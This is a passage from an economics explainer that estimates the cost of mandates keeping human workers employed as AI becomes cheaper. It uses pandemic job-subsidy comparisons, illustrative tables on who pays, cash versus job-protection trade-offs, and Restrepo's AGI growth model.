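| Australia's JobKeeper, first phase | A$100,000 | Six months |
| German short-time work | At least €44,000 | 2020 |
| French short-time work, all firms | 45% of a year's labour cost | 2009 |
| French short-time work, hardest-hit firms | 7% of a year's labour cost | 2009 |

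The figures cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, windfall effects, meaning payments for jobs that would have survived anyway, explain much of the cost of the expensive schemes. JobKeeper, for example, cost only about A$20,000 per recipient. A subsidy for jobs that AI would otherwise take over should waste less money this way, so its cost per job saved would be closer to the payment itself.

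### An illustrative projection

The following figures are illustrative, not a forecast. If a job pays €50,000 a year and AI can do the same work for half the wage, keeping a human worker costs an extra €25,000 a year. The extra cost rises to €40,000 if AI costs 20% of the wage, and to €47,500 if it costs 5%. Most of the increase comes while AI is still fairly expensive. At €47,500 a year, keeping a person in one post for 20 years costs an extra €950,000.

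For a whole economy, the cost also depends on how many jobs the mandate covers. Suppose wages make up 60% of output. The yearly cost is then

*share of output = 0.6 × share of the wage bill protected × share of the wage that AI saves*

| Share of the wage bill protected | AI saves 50% of the wage | AI saves 80% | AI saves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% of output | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 9.0% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
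| 60% | 18.0% | 28.8% | 34.2% |

Germany spent roughly 0.6% of its output on short-time work in 2020, so even the smallest figure in the table is about five times as large. The cost depends more on the number of protected jobs than on the price of AI. It nearly doubles as the saving rises from 50% to 95%, but rises sixfold if the mandate spreads from 10% of the wage bill to 60%. A government that adds new occupations as AI reaches them would move both down and to the right in the table.

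These percentages measure what somebody has to pay, which may differ from what the economy loses. If a bank replaces a €50,000 clerk with AI that costs €10,000, it saves €40,000. The economy gains that much only if the clerk then produces something else worth €50,000. If the clerk finds no other work, the economy produces the same output as before but has used €10,000 of computing to free the clerk's time. In that case, most of what the bank pays under a mandate is a transfer to the clerk.

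The projection also holds wages and output fixed. If competition from AI lowered the clerk's wage to €30,000, the gap would halve to €20,000. If output doubled and protected workers' pay stayed the same, the 14.4% in the middle of the table would fall to 7.2%. If output and their pay both doubled while AI cost the same as before, the 14.4% would rise to 16.2%.

### Paying for attendance or barring the AI

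The projection assumes that AI does the same amount of work as the person for less money. Once AI can do much more, the cost of keeping workers depends heavily on whether the mandate lets AI do the extra work.

Suppose a translation agency is allowed to use AI but must keep paying a translator €50,000 a year. If it has no other work for the translator, the mandate costs it €50,000, however cheap or capable the AI becomes. Such a rule in effect transfers income to people on condition that they come to work, so its direct cost can never exceed the protected wage bill, which would be 60% of the original output if the rule covered every job in the illustration.

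Now suppose the law bars AI from translation, although AI would cost only 5% of the wage and let the agency sell ten times as much. Customers would value the additional text less, say at €20,000 for the amount that one translator produces in a year. The nine additional amounts would be worth €180,000 and cost €22,500 to produce. The ban then costs

*€47,500 + (€180,000 − €22,500) = €205,000*

a year, or about four times the wage. This figure has no ceiling, because it includes everything AI would have added. It may also be invisible, since nobody sends a bill for translations that never existed.

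### How competition divides the bill

Who pays for keeping workers depends partly on whether the cost rises with sales. If an insurer pays a claims handler €50,000 a year to assess 1,000 claims, each claim costs €50 to assess. If AI could do it for €10, a law requiring a person to assess every claim would cost every insurer €40 more per claim than using AI. Where competition keeps premiums close to costs, customers will pay about that amount through higher premiums. A monopolist would probably absorb some of it. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist passes on half.

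If some competitors escape the rule, they set the price, and the insurer's owners have to pay instead.

A duty to keep all 100 handlers would instead oblige the insurer to pay them €5 million a year, however many policies it sells. If AI assesses the claims, the duty doesn't raise the cost of selling another policy, so the insurer gains nothing by raising its premiums. Its owners bear the €5 million at first, but with a 30% tax on profits, the treasury would collect €1.5 million less, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost even without a subsidy. Over time, investors may put less money into insurance, and premiums may then rise because fewer insurers compete.

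Other workers can also pay, because an employer with a fixed budget for pay may offer smaller raises to everyone else or hire fewer people. In Germany, part of this transfer was explicit and came from the unemployment insurance fund, which entered 2020 with reserves of €25.8 billion from past contributions. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit used €19.9 billion of these reserves to cover its deficit for the year and borrowed another €6.9 billion from the federal government, which planned to forgive the debt. Short-time work was the largest cause of the deficit. Walwei finds it hard to justify using contributors' savings in a crisis that did not begin in the economy, and points out that this left the fund less able to deal with the next crisis.

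A mandate that raises prices doesn't have to appear in any public budget, which may make it easier to pass than a tax of the same size. But customers pay the same higher prices regardless of what they can afford. A tax could be set higher for people who profit from AI, including those whose own firms employ hardly anyone.

### The same money without the job

A government that wants to protect people's incomes could pay them directly. The United States did this on a large scale during the pandemic, alongside the Paycheck Protection Program, and Autor and colleagues compared where the money went. About 72% of the program's 2020 loans ended up with the richest fifth of households, mostly because business owners tend to be rich. The poorest two fifths received 52% of unemployment benefits. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each dollar spent on the loans raised output by $0.36, compared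 with $0.60 for stimulus cheques and $0.67 for expanded unemployment benefits.

This comparison understates how well job subsidies could work. Autor and colleagues attribute the loans' poor results to a lack of targeting, which they consider a defensible trade-off for getting the money out quickly. A government that expects AI to take over jobs has more time to prepare. The loans were also meant to keep firms in business, unlike the benefits and cheques.

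Compared with a ban on AI, paying the translator the same €50,000 to stay at home has one additional cost, which is the AI that does the work. Cash is the better use of the money if the translator's free time, any new work they find and any additional output from the AI are together worth more than that:

| AI's cost as a share of a €50,000 wage | What the translator's time and any additional output must be worth |
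|---|---|
| 50% | €25,000 |
| 20% | €10,000 |
| 5% | €2,500 |

The case for cash thus becomes stronger as AI gets cheaper, except for people who value the job for its own sake.

If the employer may use AI, paying an idle translator costs the same whether they attend or stay away, so the government could let each person choose. It would need another reason to make attendance compulsory, such as the overlooked benefits of work that Korinek and Juelfs consider.

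It is also uncertain whether a mandate would preserve what people value about work. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) observes that work has given people a central role in production, and asks whether it would still mean much to them if it made no difference to anyone's living standards. In a later version, described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Restrepo adds that work gave people the sense that they would be missed. A translator who sits beside software that needs no help has colleagues and a salary but would not be missed. A ban on AI would make the translator necessary, but only because of the law. That might satisfy some people, particularly if their customers are grateful, but it seems unlikely to satisfy everyone.

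### Whether a richer economy could afford it

AI that makes human work unnecessary should also make the economy much richer, so the same mandate might become easier to afford. Restrepo's paper provides a way to check this by modeling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". In the model, compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

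Once AI does all the work that is essential to growth, people and computers become interchangeable in production, as in Korinek's extreme case. In a simplified version with one kind of worker, write *Q* for compute, *N* for the number of workers, *h* for the compute needed to do one worker's job and *A* for what a unit of compute produces. Then

*output = A × (Q + hN)*

and the wage is *A × h*, the value of the compute that a worker saves. Adding compute raises output but not the wage. Labour's share of income therefore falls toward zero, although wages do not.

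Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn more after AGI than they did before it. If they earned less, some of them could set up a separate economy without AGI and earn their old wages there. This argument fails if AI and people compete for something scarce, such as land. It also doesn't apply to each occupation separately, so translators' wages, for example, could collapse while the average rose.

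Consider an economy of 100 workers, each of whom could earn 1 in the market after AGI. A fifth of them earned 2 before, and a mandate makes employers go on paying them more than the market would:

| Total output | Labour's share at market wages | Cost of keeping the old wage of 2 | Cost if their pay keeps up with output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 10% of output | 10% of output |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 18% |
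| 10,000 | 1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |

A rich enough economy could easily afford to keep paying people their old wages. Giving them a constant share of its growing income would be much harder, but they may come to expect that as they watch owners of compute get rich.

A particular employer may be unable to afford what the whole economy can. In the model, nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of compute. A translation agency that must pay old wages is no richer than before, and may face rivals that pay much less. To draw on the new wealth, the government would have to tax compute or own some of it. Restrepo suggests universal dividends, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Either could finance jobs or provide incomes without requiring work.

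Wages may also rise before they fall. If AI learns different kinds of work at unpredictable times, people in the jobs it cannot yet do may earn far more than they eventually will. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on American data-centre projects already earn about 32% more than others in their trade. A mandate that fixed wages at such a peak would later be especially expensive.

Growth does much less to make a ban on AI affordable. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which need not. Energy, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and judicial work may be accessory, though Restrepo stresses that these are only guesses.

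Suppose the law reserves a bottleneck task for people, and a 1% increase in this task raises output by 0.1%. If AI multiplies all other work by 100, output rises 63-fold. If AI also multiplied the reserved task by 100, output would rise 100-fold, so the law reduces output by 37%. If AI multiplies the other work by 10,000, the loss is 60%. The people who do the reserved task would become very rich, because in this example they keep a tenth of a growing economy. Reserving accessory work would reduce output much less. AI might never take over some of that work anyway, because the compute would be worth more elsewhere.

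Science could be the most expensive work to reserve. In Restrepo's model, automated research makes output grow faster than compute does. Write *g* for the growth rate of compute and *β* for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Output then grows at

*g × (1 + 1/β)*

If compute grows by 10% a year and *β* is 2, output grows by 15% a year. If a staffing rule for researchers nearly stopped technological progress, output would grow by only about 10% a year. After 30 years, the economy would be roughly a quarter of the size it would have been without the rule, even though the rule might have covered very few jobs.
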